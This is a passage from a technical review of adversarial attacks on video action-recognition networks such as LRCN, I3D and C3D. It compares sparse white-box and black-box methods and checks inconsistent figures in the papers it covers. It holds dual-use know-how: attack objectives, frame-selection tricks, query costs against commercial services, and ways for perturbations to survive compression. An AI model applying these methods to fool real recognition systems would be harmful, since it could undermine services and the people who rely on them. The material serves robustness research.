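The superpixel attack's 96% on UCF101 is doubtful, because Du and colleagues report 84% for the same experiment in two other tables, with the same number of queries and the same temporal sparsity. They may have copied the HMDB51 figure by mistake. If 84% is correct, the attack's lead over V-BAD on UCF101 is 8 percentage points rather than 20.

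V-BAD also did far better in its original tests. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) attacked a similar model, an image network followed by an LSTM. Their untargeted attacks succeeded on every video, with an average of 784 queries on UCF101 and 197 on HMDB51. Targeted attacks succeeded on 93.1% of videos with 84,294 queries on UCF101, and on 98.0% with 44,944 queries on HMDB51.

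Du and colleagues don't say whether the attacks they compare are targeted or untargeted. Their fooling rate counts any wrong label, which suggests untargeted attacks. If so, V-BAD needed 51 times as many queries in their tests as in its original tests on UCF101, and 122 times as many on HMDB51. Going by the original figures, V-BAD would need far fewer queries than the superpixel attack if the attacks were untargeted, but more if they were targeted.

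The networks and rules differ too much to settle this. Jiang and colleagues used a different image network and 32 frames instead of 16, and left failed attacks out of their query averages. They also limited each change to 5% of the brightness range, which the superpixel attack doesn't do. The superpixel attack clearly leaves more of the video untouched, but its advantage in queries depends on a rerun in which V-BAD performed unexpectedly badly.

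### What superpixels save in queries

Du and colleagues ran the black-box attack on LRCN with and without SLIC. The temporal sparsity stayed at 81.25% throughout.

| Dataset | Fooling rate with SLIC | Without | Queries with SLIC | Without | Pixels changed with SLIC | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 84% | 84% | 19,677 | 26,674 | 0.140% | 0.054% |
| HMDB51 | 96% | 94% | 14,776 | 15,443 | 0.160% | 0.032% |

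Superpixels cut the number of queries by 26% on UCF101 but by only 4% on HMDB51. The error formula suggests a much larger saving, because without superpixels a frame has 25 times as many unknowns on UCF101 and about 13 times as many on HMDB51, even if each pixel counts as only one. But if both versions of the attack use the same number of samples per round, better estimates save queries only by reducing the number of rounds. The number of queries used to score frames doesn't depend on superpixels.

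Grouping pixels has saved more queries in other attacks. Ilyas and colleagues tested an image attack on the images that ordinary NES could fool. Reusing earlier gradient estimates reduced the average from 1,735 queries to 1,214, and adding square tiles reduced it further to 703. Reuse works because the gradient changes little from one step to the next, but the superpixel attack, as described, starts a new estimate every round. On video, Jiang and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on their LSTM network needed about a third fewer queries with even random groups of pixels than with single pixels. In another test, attacks using groups of neighbouring pixels needed 36% fewer queries than those using random groups.

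Without superpixels, the attack changed 2.6 times fewer pixels on UCF101 and 5 times fewer on HMDB51, which is harder to explain. The estimated derivatives should be much less accurate without superpixels, so by Du and colleagues' reasoning the attack should have to change more pixels. Perhaps the accuracy of the derivatives matters less than they assume, and a good part of the success comes from changing almost any pixels in the right frame for long enough.

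### How realistic the attack is

The attack needs more information than many services provide. Its saliency map uses the scores of all 101 or 51 classes, while V-BAD needs only the top label and its probability. If the scores are probabilities, the 2015 form of the map would need only the target class's score, but a service may not return it. In 2018, Ilyas, Engstrom and their co-authors cited Google Cloud Vision as a service that returned scores for only some of the top classes, and Google Photos as one that returned labels without scores.

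They also measured how much the missing information matters, in targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Only the top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores didn't stop these attacks, but it made them more than 200 times as long. Du and colleagues don't test their attack with partial scores or labels alone.

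Ilyas and colleagues cite an image service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the superpixel attack would cost about $30 to $120 per video, though a service that processes whole clips would probably charge more. Detection is a bigger problem for the attacker than cost, because a service could easily notice tens of thousands of nearly identical clips, along with many that are black except for one frame.

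Newer superpixel attacks on images need far fewer queries. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) hides random sets of superpixels, uses the scores to work out which ones matter most to the classifier, and changes those. Against Inception V3, the image network inside Du and colleagues' LRCN, its untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 72 queries. Targeted attacks took 1,614 queries and succeeded on 65.7%. A sparse attack on video may not achieve the same saving, because *SPARC* attacks single images and changes whole superpixels instead of a few pixels in each.

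Du and colleagues introduce their work with examples of physical attacks, such as altered road signs and patterned glasses that fool face recognition. They concede that their own method doesn't carry over to the physical world, so an attacker would have to edit the digital video after the camera records it and before the classifier receives it.

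## Perturbing a few whole frames: the l2,1 and DeepSAVA attacks

The l2,1 attack, which Du and colleagues used as their white-box comparison, limits the number of changed frames instead of the number of changed pixels. Wei and colleagues released it in 2018 and published it at AAAI in 2019. It can change every pixel in the frames it selects, usually by very little. A later attack, DeepSAVA, also searches for the best frame to change and slightly warps the picture. It fooled one network on nearly every video by changing a single frame out of 40.

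### The l2,1 objective

The untargeted version looks for the perturbation E that minimises

λ‖E‖₂,₁ − log(1 − p_y),

where p_y is the probability that the network gives the true label for the attacked clip, and λ sets how much the size of the perturbation counts. The second term is large while the network is confident in the true label and falls to 0 as p_y does. For a targeted attack with chosen label g, it becomes + log(1 − p_g), which keeps falling as p_g approaches 1. An ordinary gradient method called Adam does the minimising.

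The l2,1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of its l2 norms in each frame. Suppose the perturbation has an l2 norm of 3 in one frame and 0.1 in another. Removing the smaller one lowers the l2,1 norm from 3.1 to 3. The plain l2 norm of the whole clip falls by only 0.0017, from √(9 + 0.01) to 3, so that norm barely penalizes a small leftover perturbation.

The derivatives show the same thing. The gradient of ‖Eₜ‖₂ is Eₜ/‖Eₜ‖₂, which has length 1 however small Eₜ becomes. The penalty therefore pulls every perturbed frame towards zero with the same strength, λ, and a frame stays perturbed only if the second term of the objective pulls back at least as hard. Inside a frame the plain l2 norm applies, so nothing pushes individual pixels to exactly zero. (At Eₜ = 0 the gradient is 0/0, so Wei and colleagues start from 0.0001 instead.)

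With the norm alone, the attacker can't decide in advance how many frames will change, so Wei and colleagues add a temporal mask M, which is 1 in the frames the attack may change and 0 elsewhere, and replace E with M × E throughout. The mask also guarantees that the other frames stay unchanged, whereas in the unmasked examples the perturbation in later frames fell only to almost zero.

When the mask allows only one frame, the l2,1 norm equals the l2 norm. The l2,1 norm's bias toward perturbing few frames therefore does not contribute to the attack's best-known result, a 59.7% fooling rate with one frame.

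### How a perturbation propagates

The target networks work like LRCN, so a change to one frame can also alter the outputs at later frames. Wei and colleagues call this propagation.

The evidence is a handful of example videos. In one, the network labels a "BabyCrawling" video as "PlayingBasketball" at every frame, although the last 20 frames have almost no perturbation. In four others, the attack changes only the first eight frames, and the network still mislabels the clean frames that follow. In one of these four, the correct label returns for the final four frames, so the effect can wear off. The published version adds four successful attacks on randomly chosen frames, which suggests that the perturbed frames needn't come first, but it gives no success rate for them.

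### Fewer frames need stronger changes

Wei and colleagues then varied the number of perturbed frames in 40-frame UCF101 clips. The last column below converts their MAP to an average over the whole clip, assuming they averaged it over the perturbed frames only.

| Frames perturbed | Fooling rate | Reported MAP | MAP over the whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.0698 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.6145 | 0.123 |
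| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 | 0.048 |

That assumption greatly affects the estimated size of the change. The published formula divides by "the number of pixels" without specifying which pixels. If it means every pixel in the clip, the one-frame attack puts 40 frames' worth of change into a single frame, an average of 77 levels per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even if that figure is a sum across three colour channels, each channel would change by about 26 levels, which a viewer would almost certainly notice. If the formula counts only the pixels in the perturbed frame, the average change is about 2 levels.

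The second reading is almost certainly right. Wei and colleagues plot MAP frame by frame elsewhere, and they say the one-frame examples look the same as the clean frames, which would make no sense if the perturbation were 77 levels.

On this reading, the one-frame attack changes its frame about 28 times as strongly as the dense version changes each of its frames, but it changes the clip less overall and fails on four videos in ten. Perturbing eight frames was enough for a 100% fooling rate, although the total change was larger than when the attack could perturb all 40 frames.

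Ordinary video files store brightness in whole levels, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. Saving the video may therefore remove much of the effect of a perturbation that averages 0.07 levels, unless most of the change is in a few pixels.

### Shorter clips and transfer to other networks

Propagation also lets the attacker save time by computing a perturbation on the first part of a video, then putting the altered frames back into the full video. This is faster because the network runs on a shorter clip. One round of optimisation took 2.853 seconds with all 40 frames, 1.367 seconds with 20 and 0.0947 seconds with one.

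For this shortcut, Wei and colleagues used the plain l2 norm because it fooled the network more often than the l2,1 norm. The l2,1 norm removes the perturbation from the later frames of the short clip, so less perturbation carries into the clean frames that follow.

The l2 version, with 20 of 40 frames perturbed, was used to test whether perturbations made for one network also fool others. The plain RNN, a basic recurrent network, has a short memory, while the LSTM and its simpler relative, the GRU, can retain information for longer. The pooling network has no recurrent part and averages over frames.

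| Network attacked | Made for plain RNN | Made for LSTM | Made for GRU | Made for pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 95.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 95.2% | 100% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| GRU | 95.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Pooling | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 87.3% |

The pooling network was the hardest to fool with perturbations made for another network. This fits the propagation account, because the pooling network's outputs at clean frames can't change. But it still misclassified at least two thirds of the videos, so a good part of the success came simply from corrupting half the frames. All four networks also seem to use the same kind of image network, which would make transfer easier than between unrelated designs.

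The samples were probably small, since the percentages in the four columns match whole numbers of successes out of 62, 69, 66 and 63 videos, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Differences of two or three points between cells therefore mean little, but the gap between pooling and the LSTM is too large to dismiss.

Wei and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, each made to work on many videos. These fooled the network on all the training videos and 95.2% of the test videos.

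### DeepSAVA: noise, a warp and a search for the frame

*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepSAVA, another white-box attack that perturbs a few whole frames. It differs from the l2,1 attack in three ways.

First, it combines additive noise with a warp. The warp gives each pixel a small horizontal and vertical displacement and takes its colour from the displaced position in the original frame. The result resembles slight camera shake. Because the warped frame changes smoothly with the displacements, gradient descent can adjust them as well as the noise.

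The second difference is that DeepSAVA looks for the best frame. It can't use gradient descent for this, since a frame is either selected or not, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching when each trial is expensive:

1. Pick the frame that, judging by the results so far, promises the largest improvement.
2. Optimise the noise and the warp on that frame with Adam, and record the final loss.
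3. Repeat for a fixed number of trials.
4. Keep the frame with the best result and compute the final attack on it.

An attacker choosing one frame out of 40 could also try them all. Mu and colleagues did this for 100 videos. It took 70.4 seconds per video, compared with 16.1 for Bayesian optimisation, and the fooling rates were identical. Two other search methods took about 200 seconds. An efficient search should matter more when the attacker chooses several frames, since there are 91,390 ways to choose four frames from 40.

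The third difference is the measure of size. DeepSAVA minimises

λ(1 − SSIM) − log(1 − p_y),

where SSIM, the structural similarity index, replaces the norm.

### What SSIM measures

SSIM compares the same small window in two pictures. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pixel values in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, and σ₁₂ the covariance, then

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)].

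The factors with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1. The window slides across the frame one pixel at a time, and the scores are then combined.

The table shows two changes to a window of four pixels, ignoring the constants.

| | Pixel values | l2 norm of change | Largest change | SSIM |
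|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brightened evenly | 110, 120, 130, 140 | 20 | 10 | 0.997 |
| Changed unevenly | 110, 100, 110, 140 | 20 | 10 | 0.714 |

The norms are the same for both changes, but SSIM falls much further when the pattern changes. Mu and colleagues argue that SSIM is closer to human perception than a norm is, and less sensitive to slight rotation or scaling. Their example pictures only weakly support the claim about rotation and scaling. A frame with noise alone has an SSIM of 0.92 and a norm of 3.72. Adding rotation, scaling or both leaves SSIM at 0.91 or 0.92 and raises the norm by 5% to 11%, to between 3.91 and 4.12.

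As with MAP, it is unclear whether the SSIM loss is averaged over the whole clip, because the main text sums it over frames while an appendix averages it over the whole video. The results fit the sum. On I3D, a 3D convolutional network, the average loss was 0.0233. If that were an average over 40 frames, the one perturbed frame would have an SSIM of 0.07 and look almost unrelated to the original. If it is a sum, the frame's SSIM is about 0.98, which is consistent with the example pictures.

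### Results with one frame

Mu and colleagues attacked 200 randomly chosen videos per test, each 40 frames long, with at most 100 rounds of optimisation. They repeated every test ten times. Besides I3D, they targeted an image network followed by an LSTM, and Inception V3 without a recurrent part.

| Network and dataset | l2,1 attack, first frame | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, best frame |
|---|---|---|---|
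| LSTM network, UCF101 | 52.77% | 56.22% | 57.22% |
| LSTM network, HMDB51 | 95.2% | 99.27% | 100% |
| I3D, UCF101 | 10.12% | 47.57% | 99.89% |
| I3D, HMDB51 | 5.74% | 46.39% | 99.92% |
| Inception V3, UCF101 | 42.25% | 68.86% | 70.39% |
| Inception V3, HMDB51 | 45.82% | 68.98% | 74.74% |

The most striking result is for I3D, which Mu and colleagues summarise as 99.5% to 100%. I3D was the most accurate of the three classifiers, at 94.9% on UCF101 and 80% on HMDB51, but its high accuracy did not protect it. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models*, repeat the figure and use DeepSAVA's attacked videos to train more robust classifiers.

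Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the LSTM network is the most robust holds only on UCF101. On HMDB51, where the network's accuracy was 43%, the attack fooled it on every video.

The Inception V3 rates are surprisingly high for a network without memory. If the network averaged probabilities over 40 frames, one altered frame could reduce the true label's lead by at most five percentage points, which would rarely be enough to change the prediction. The network probably averages raw scores, or combines the frames in some other way that lets one extreme frame outweigh the rest.

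### What the warp and the frame choice contribute

Mu and colleagues also ran the parts of DeepSAVA separately on UCF101. The first three rows show attacks on the first frame or, in the second column, the first four frames.

| Method | LSTM network, 1 frame | LSTM network, 4 frames | Inception V3, 1 frame | I3D, 1 frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 52.77% | 91.28% | 42.45% | 10.12% |
| Warp only | 55.27% | 91.89% | 63.91% | 29.99% |
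| Noise and warp | 56.22% | 92.99% | 68.86% | 47.57% |
| Noise and warp, best frames | 57.22% | 93.51% | 70.39% | 99.89% |

The warp helps the attack a lot on Inception V3 and I3D but very little on the LSTM network. Searching for the frame adds 52 points on I3D but at most two on the other networks, which is within the margin of error. This makes sense for the LSTM network, because the first frame is already a good choice and the search often picks early frames.

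The table doesn't include an attack that adds only noise to the best frame, which would separate the two effects on I3D. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *Just One Moment*, using a different version of I3D trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of clips of 400 actions. They added noise to one well-chosen frame in 32, without any warp. This fooled I3D on 83% of 4,000 videos with changes of at most 2 levels, and on practically all of them with changes of at most 16. The choice of frame may therefore explain most of DeepSAVA's success on I3D.

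Hwang and colleagues also found out why the choice of frame matters. In their I3D, attacks worked much better on every fourth frame from frame 3 to frame 31, because the network relies mainly on those frames. The first layer combines five frames at a time and moves forward two frames per step, and the next layer skips every second result. The first layer's weights are also very uneven, with an average size of 0.10 for the last of the five frames and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the others.

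SlowFast, another of the tested networks, has one branch that reads all 32 frames and one that reads every fourth. Its vulnerable frames are exactly those that both branches read. A third network, ir-CSN, doesn't skip frames in its early layers, and its vulnerability was fairly even across frames.

Mu and colleagues always applied the l2,1 attack to the first frame, although its mask can select any frame, so its 10% on I3D is a poor measure of the attack itself. When Hwang and colleagues ran it on their three networks, it fooled I3D on 81% of videos, SlowFast on 72% and ir-CSN on 68%. They attribute its failure to do better to its reliance on recurrent memory. Their own attack, limited to changes of 2 levels, reached 83%, 73% and 60% on the same networks, and it clearly beat the l2,1 attack only with larger changes.

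### Equal budgets

DeepSAVA's lead also depends on how the comparison limits the attacks. Mu and colleagues repeated the one-frame test on UCF101 with a fixed distance from the original and up to 500 rounds:

| Network and limit | l2,1 attack | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, best frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, l2,1 distance 0.08 | 40.51% | 48.1% | 88.61% |
| I3D, l2,1 distance 0.1 | 60% | 58.22% | 91.25% |
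| I3D, SSIM 0.98 | 8.06% | 16.56% | 35.44% |
| I3D, SSIM 0.96 | 10.1% | 51.9% | 96.20% |
| LSTM network, l2,1 distance 0.08 | 55.71% | 48.57% | 50% |
| LSTM network, l2,1 distance 0.1 | 58.57% | 58.57% | 57.14% |
| LSTM network, SSIM 0.96 | 50% | 47.14% | 47.14% |
| LSTM network, SSIM 0.94 | 52.85% | 52.85% | 52.85% |

On I3D, DeepSAVA with the best frame has a higher fooling rate than the l2,1 attack under every limit, though its rate drops to 35% under the strictest SSIM limit. When both attacks perturb the first frame, DeepSAVA loses its advantage at the looser l2,1 limit. On the LSTM network, the l2,1 attack does as well or better under every limit, but it is much slower. At an l2,1 distance of 0.1 on I3D, it took 24,030 seconds in total, compared with 1,484 for DeepSAVA with the best frame.

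The warp may also help the attack survive video compression. Mu and colleagues found that attacks using noise alone can stop working after compression, while DeepSAVA's can still work, but they give no success rates.

They also tested whether attacks made for one network would fool another, with seven perturbed frames. Attacks made for the LSTM fooled the GRU about 85% of the time, and vice versa. The other results are harder to interpret because the paper says the rows of its table show the network an attack was made for, but its discussion makes sense only if they show the network under attack. If the discussion is right, attacks made for recurrent networks fooled I3D on only 9% to 10% of videos, while attacks made for I3D fooled the recurrent networks on 50% to 64%.

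### Choosing frames from the gradient

With full access to the network, an attacker can rank the frames in one backward pass, without trying each one. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) compute the derivative of the predicted label's score with respect to the features that the network extracts from each frame. (This is a different group from the one behind *Structured Adversarial Attack*.) Summing a frame's derivatives gives its weight. The attack selects frames from the highest weight down until they hold a set share of the total weight, 30% for untargeted attacks and 40% for targeted ones.

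The attack then uses the l2,1 objective in two stages. While the model still predicts the correct label, the attack only tries to change the prediction. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack only shrinks the perturbation, returning to the first stage if the correct label comes back.

Xu and colleagues compared this with the l2,1 attack on a fixed set of frames, using 16-frame clips and one video per class. Every attack succeeded on every video. These are the untargeted results on UCF101:

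| Network and frame choice | Rounds | MAP over the clip | Frames left clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, gradient | 113.62 | 0.0992 | 82% |
| C3D, fixed | 144.10 | 0.1379 | 75% |
| LRCN, gradient | 34.71 | 0.0573 | 80% |
| LRCN, fixed | 50.83 | 0.0854 | 75% |

The paper defines the last column as the share of perturbed frames, which can't be right. The top-ranked frames always hold at least their proportional share of the weight, so five of the 16 frames are always enough to reach 30%.

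The gradient method needed 21% fewer rounds on C3D and 32% fewer on LRCN. The two-stage objective may account for some of this saving if the fixed-frame attack didn't also use it. The saving was only 5% for targeted attacks on C3D. Xu and colleagues suggest that the important frames change as a long attack progresses, while their method chooses them only once.

The l2,1 attack fooled LRCN on every video from both HMDB51 and UCF101 by perturbing only four of 16 frames. In the tests by Du and colleagues it perturbed eight and ten frames, though the two groups built their LRCNs from different image networks. The clip average of 0.0854 amounts to about 0.34 in each perturbed frame. That is close to the 0.61 that Wei and colleagues report for eight frames, if their MAP covers only the perturbed frames. If it covers the whole clip, their figure would be about 3.1 per perturbed frame.

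### Two meanings of "sparse"

At 112 by 112 pixels, eight whole frames contain 100,352 pixels, over 500 times as many as the 187 that the superpixel attack changes when attacking LRCN on UCF101. But the l2,1 attack changes those pixels by an average of about 0.6 levels, while the superpixel attack, which spreads its changes over about ten frames, can raise a pixel to the brightest value in its frame.

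Hwang and colleagues expect a single altered frame to escape notice because it stays on screen for only 33 to 40 milliseconds. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021), by contrast, shifts the colour of whole frames and argues that leaving some frames clean would make this colour pattern less natural-looking and easier for a viewer to detect.

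## Choosing frames and regions by querying the model

A black-box attack finds the important frames by submitting altered clips to the model, so choosing frames uses queries. The heuristic attack tests frames one at a time, while later attacks train a small network, called an agent, to choose them. In the heuristic attack's tests, choosing frames raised the total number of queries in half of the cases, and the reductions in queries came mainly from leaving out part of each frame.

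### Starting from a video of another class

*Heuristic Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2020; preprint 2019) describes the heuristic attack, in which the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. The lead author is Zhipeng Wei, and Xingxing Wei, who led the work on the l2,1 attack, is a co-author.

The superpixel attack starts from the clean clip and adds changes until the label flips. The heuristic attack instead starts with a video x̂ from another class, or from the target class in a targeted attack, and computes its difference from the clean clip x, p = x̂ − x. Adding all of p to x gives x̂, which the model assigns to the other class. The attack then searches for a much smaller change that still gives a wrong label.

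The method for shrinking the change comes from Opt-attack, an attack on still images. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the clean clip to the point where the label changes. The attack finds this distance with a binary search, then adjusts θ to make it smaller. The estimated gradient is

ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] × u,

averaged over 20 random vectors u, with β = 0.005. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. It takes many queries, because every value of g needs its own binary search.

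The attack starts with a clip that already has a wrong label, so a fooling rate of 100% means little. The useful measure is how small the perturbation is when the attack stops.

### Removing frames one at a time

Before optimising the direction, the attack reduces the number of perturbed frames:

1. Restore one frame to its clean version, leave the others changed and submit the clip. If the label is still wrong, record its probability. Do this for every frame.
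2. Sort these frames by probability, highest first. A high probability means that the attack hardly needs that frame.
3. Go down the list and try to restore each frame for good. Keep it perturbed if restoring it would bring back the correct label (or, in a targeted attack, lose the target label).

A bound on the perturbation, ω, adds a condition to step 3. After each trial, the attack measures g again and computes the MAP. The frame stays clean if the MAP is at most ω or if restoring the frame made the MAP smaller. A larger ω therefore gives fewer perturbed frames with stronger changes.

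In a tuning test on 30 UCF101 videos, the attack left 25% of the frames clean with ω = 3 and 84% clean with no bound, perturbing about 2.6 frames out of 16 in the latter case. Removing the bound raised the average change within the perturbed frames from 4.0 to 8.0 levels but cut the median number of queries from 16,085 to 14,382. Wei, Chen and colleagues chose ω = 30 for targeted attacks and ω = 3 for untargeted ones, where they gave up most of the possible temporal sparsity to keep the changes weak.

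### What image saliency adds

The attack also limits its changes to the salient (visually prominent) part of each frame. It finds this part with a standard method that compares the frame's frequency spectrum with a smoothed version of it. The region ratio, φ, sets the share of the frame that the attack may change.

This saliency is very different from the Jacobian saliency of the superpixel attack because it depends only on the image. Computing it takes no queries, but the resulting map would be the same for any network and any target, even if the network relied on the background. Networks may well do so on UCF101, where the scenery often reveals the action.

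Image saliency can therefore narrow the search to an area, but it can't show which pixels to change or whether to brighten or darken them. At φ = 0.6, the attack may change about 7,500 pixels in a 112 by 112 frame, whereas the white-box superpixel attack changes around 20 in most experiments.

The tuning results show what a smaller region does:

| Region ratio φ | Fooling rate | Median queries | MAP over the clip | MAP in the changed area |
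|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 16,085 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 13,845 | 3.45 | 4.63 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 14,125 | 3.22 | 5.76 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 12,336 | 2.63 | 7.02 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 8,770 | 1.59 | 8.72 |

Wei, Chen and colleagues chose 0.6 for untargeted attacks and 0.8 for targeted ones. They write that 0.6 reduces queries by 22% and MAP by 26%, but their table gives reductions of 12% and 13%. They don't test random regions of the same size, so it's unclear whether saliency helps or any region of that size would work as well.

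### Results of the heuristic attack

The table gives the median number of queries for Opt-attack, which perturbs the whole clip, and for the heuristic attack with and without the region limit. Every attack succeeded on every video.

| Attack | Opt-attack | Frames only | Frames and regions | MAP, Opt-attack | MAP, frames and regions | Pixels left clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | | | | | | |
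| C3D, UCF101 | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 | 4.25 | 3.03 | 54% |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 48% |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 14,510 | 13,537 | 10,616 | 2.89 | 2.38 | 57% |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 18,655 | 15,370 | 13,312 | 2.76 | 1.54 | 62% |
| **Targeted** | | | | | | |
| C3D, UCF101 | 207,945 | 313,229 | 167,217 | 9.09 | 10.86 | 34% |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 445,279 | 566,719 | 399,655 | 13.48 | 11.21 | 47% |
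| C3D, HMDB51 | 205,287 | 196,372 | 144,918 | 6.57 | 9.61 | 29% |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 224,414 | 339,367 | 206,120 | 3.86 | 12.80 | 43% |

In untargeted attacks, the full method needed 27% to 32% fewer queries than Opt-attack. The reduction for C3D on HMDB51 was 26.8%, slightly below the paper's headline claim of "more than 28%" on both datasets. The reduction for targeted attacks was 8% to 29%.

Selecting frames without the region limit increased the number of queries in four of the eight cases, one untargeted and three targeted. Adding the region limit reduced it in all eight. The attack also isn't very sparse in time. With φ = 0.6, the shares of clean pixels imply that untargeted attacks changed about 10 to 14 of the 16 frames.

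Targeted attacks often got worse in other respects. The MAP rose in three of the four cases and more than tripled for LRCN on HMDB51. Wei, Chen and colleagues suggest that the salient parts of the clean video may contribute little to the target class, and that sparse starting directions can leave the optimisation stuck at a poor solution.

The attack did much worse in later tests that limited the number of queries. Its untargeted version succeeded on 49% to 79% of videos with a limit of 30,000 queries, and on 30% to 58% with a limit of 15,000. Its targeted version failed on every video with a limit of 60,000.

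### Teaching an agent to choose frames

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Wei and Li, 2020) uses this to choose frames in an attack called SVA. An image network turns each frame into a list of features, an LSTM processes these features in both directions, and the agent gives each frame a probability of selection. The attack then perturbs the selected frames using gradients from NES, and the result of the attack helps train the agent.

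The total reward is R = R_div + 2R_rep + 3R_attack, with these parts:

- R_div is higher when the selected frames differ from each other.
- R_rep is higher when every frame in the clip resembles at least one selected frame.
- R_attack is exp(−P/0.05), where P is the mean perturbation on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agent receives 99.9% of R_attack if the attack uses more than 15,000 queries, and −1 if it uses more than 30,000. With P = 0.01, for example, it receives 0.819 for an attack with 1,000 queries and 0.818 for one with 29,000. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to keep the perturbation small, but almost no incentive to save queries as long as it stays below 30,000.

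Yan and colleagues also tested SVAL, a version without R_attack. Its agent learns from the videos alone, without querying the model during training, and aims for a fixed share of clean frames. The table gives fooling rates and average queries for untargeted attacks, with a limit of 30,000 queries.

| Network and dataset | Heuristic | SVAL | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 79%, 13,610 | 83%, 8,368 | 86%, 9,402 |
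| LRCN, UCF101 | 49%, 9,460 | 68%, 4,132 | 63%, 6,132 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 78%, 11,871 | 94%, 10,728 | 98%, 24,949 |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 66%, 15,663 | 68%, 10,892 | 64%, 18,868 |

SVA used 31% and 35% fewer queries than the heuristic attack on UCF101, but on HMDB51 it used 20% more for LRCN and 110% more for C3D. SVAL used 10% to 56% fewer queries than the heuristic attack and fewer than SVA in every case. These averages reportedly leave out failed attacks, so an attack that succeeds on more of the difficult videos can look less efficient.

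The agent without feedback used fewer queries and succeeded about as often, which doesn't fit well with Yan and colleagues' main argument that the choice of frames should respond to the model's feedback. Feedback did reduce the MAP in three of the four cases, and the reward mostly encourages a lower MAP.

One of the MAP comparisons is doubtful. Three of the four MAP values reported for Opt-attack match the earlier paper to four decimal places, but the fourth is 2.8320 instead of 1.8320. If 1.8320 is right, then in attacks on LRCN, SVA perturbed UCF101 clips more than the dense Opt-attack did (2.40 against 1.83).

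Targeted attacks remained difficult. With up to 60,000 queries, SVA succeeded on 32% to 41% of videos.

### Deleting frames in sequence

*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) starts from the difference between two videos, as the heuristic attack does, but uses an agent to decide which frame to restore next. The agent's input is the difference that remains after its earlier choices, so its ranking can change as it goes. During pretraining, the reward is 1 if the label is still wrong, 0 if restoring the frame brings back the correct label, and −1 if the agent picks a frame it has already restored. For targeted attacks, a second round of training replaces the 1 with the probability of the target label.

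This attack also uses image saliency, which marks places that differ from their surroundings. For targeted attacks, it combines the salient regions of the clean video with those of a video from the target class. This seems a sensible way to address the heuristic attack's problem with targeted attacks.

It replaces Opt-attack with Sign-OPT, which uses a single query to test whether a small turn in direction brings the label boundary closer, instead of measuring the distance each time. The average numbers of queries for untargeted attacks were:

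| Network and dataset | Opt-attack | Heuristic | Sign-OPT, whole clip | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 54,314 | 49,649 | 13,306 | 4,173 |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 12,012 | 12,585 | 4,945 | 2,202 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 21,328 | 29,071 | 4,274 | 2,637 |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 24,857 | 29,340 | 4,458 | 2,704 |

Selecting both frames and regions cut the number of queries Sign-OPT needed by 38% to 69% compared with attacking the whole clip. Changing the optimiser had a larger effect, as Sign-OPT used 61% to 85% fewer queries than the heuristic attack even when it perturbed every frame. Wang and colleagues seem to have run the heuristic attack without the region limit, which probably put it at a disadvantage. Its reported sparsity of 15% to 20% is too low for an attack limited to 60% of each frame.

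Their query counts also exclude pretraining, which took an average of 17,600 queries for untargeted attacks. Based on the reductions in the table, an attacker would have saved that many queries after about two videos for C3D on UCF101 and about eleven on HMDB51.

### Searching frames and regions together

AstFocus, introduced by Wei, Wang and Yan (2023) in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, trains two agents during the attack. One selects frames, and the other selects a patch of 65 by 65 pixels in each frame. In every round, the attack estimates the gradient with NES inside those patches, changes the pixels, and updates both agents based on the result. The patches can move between rounds, so the final perturbation is made up of overlapping patches.

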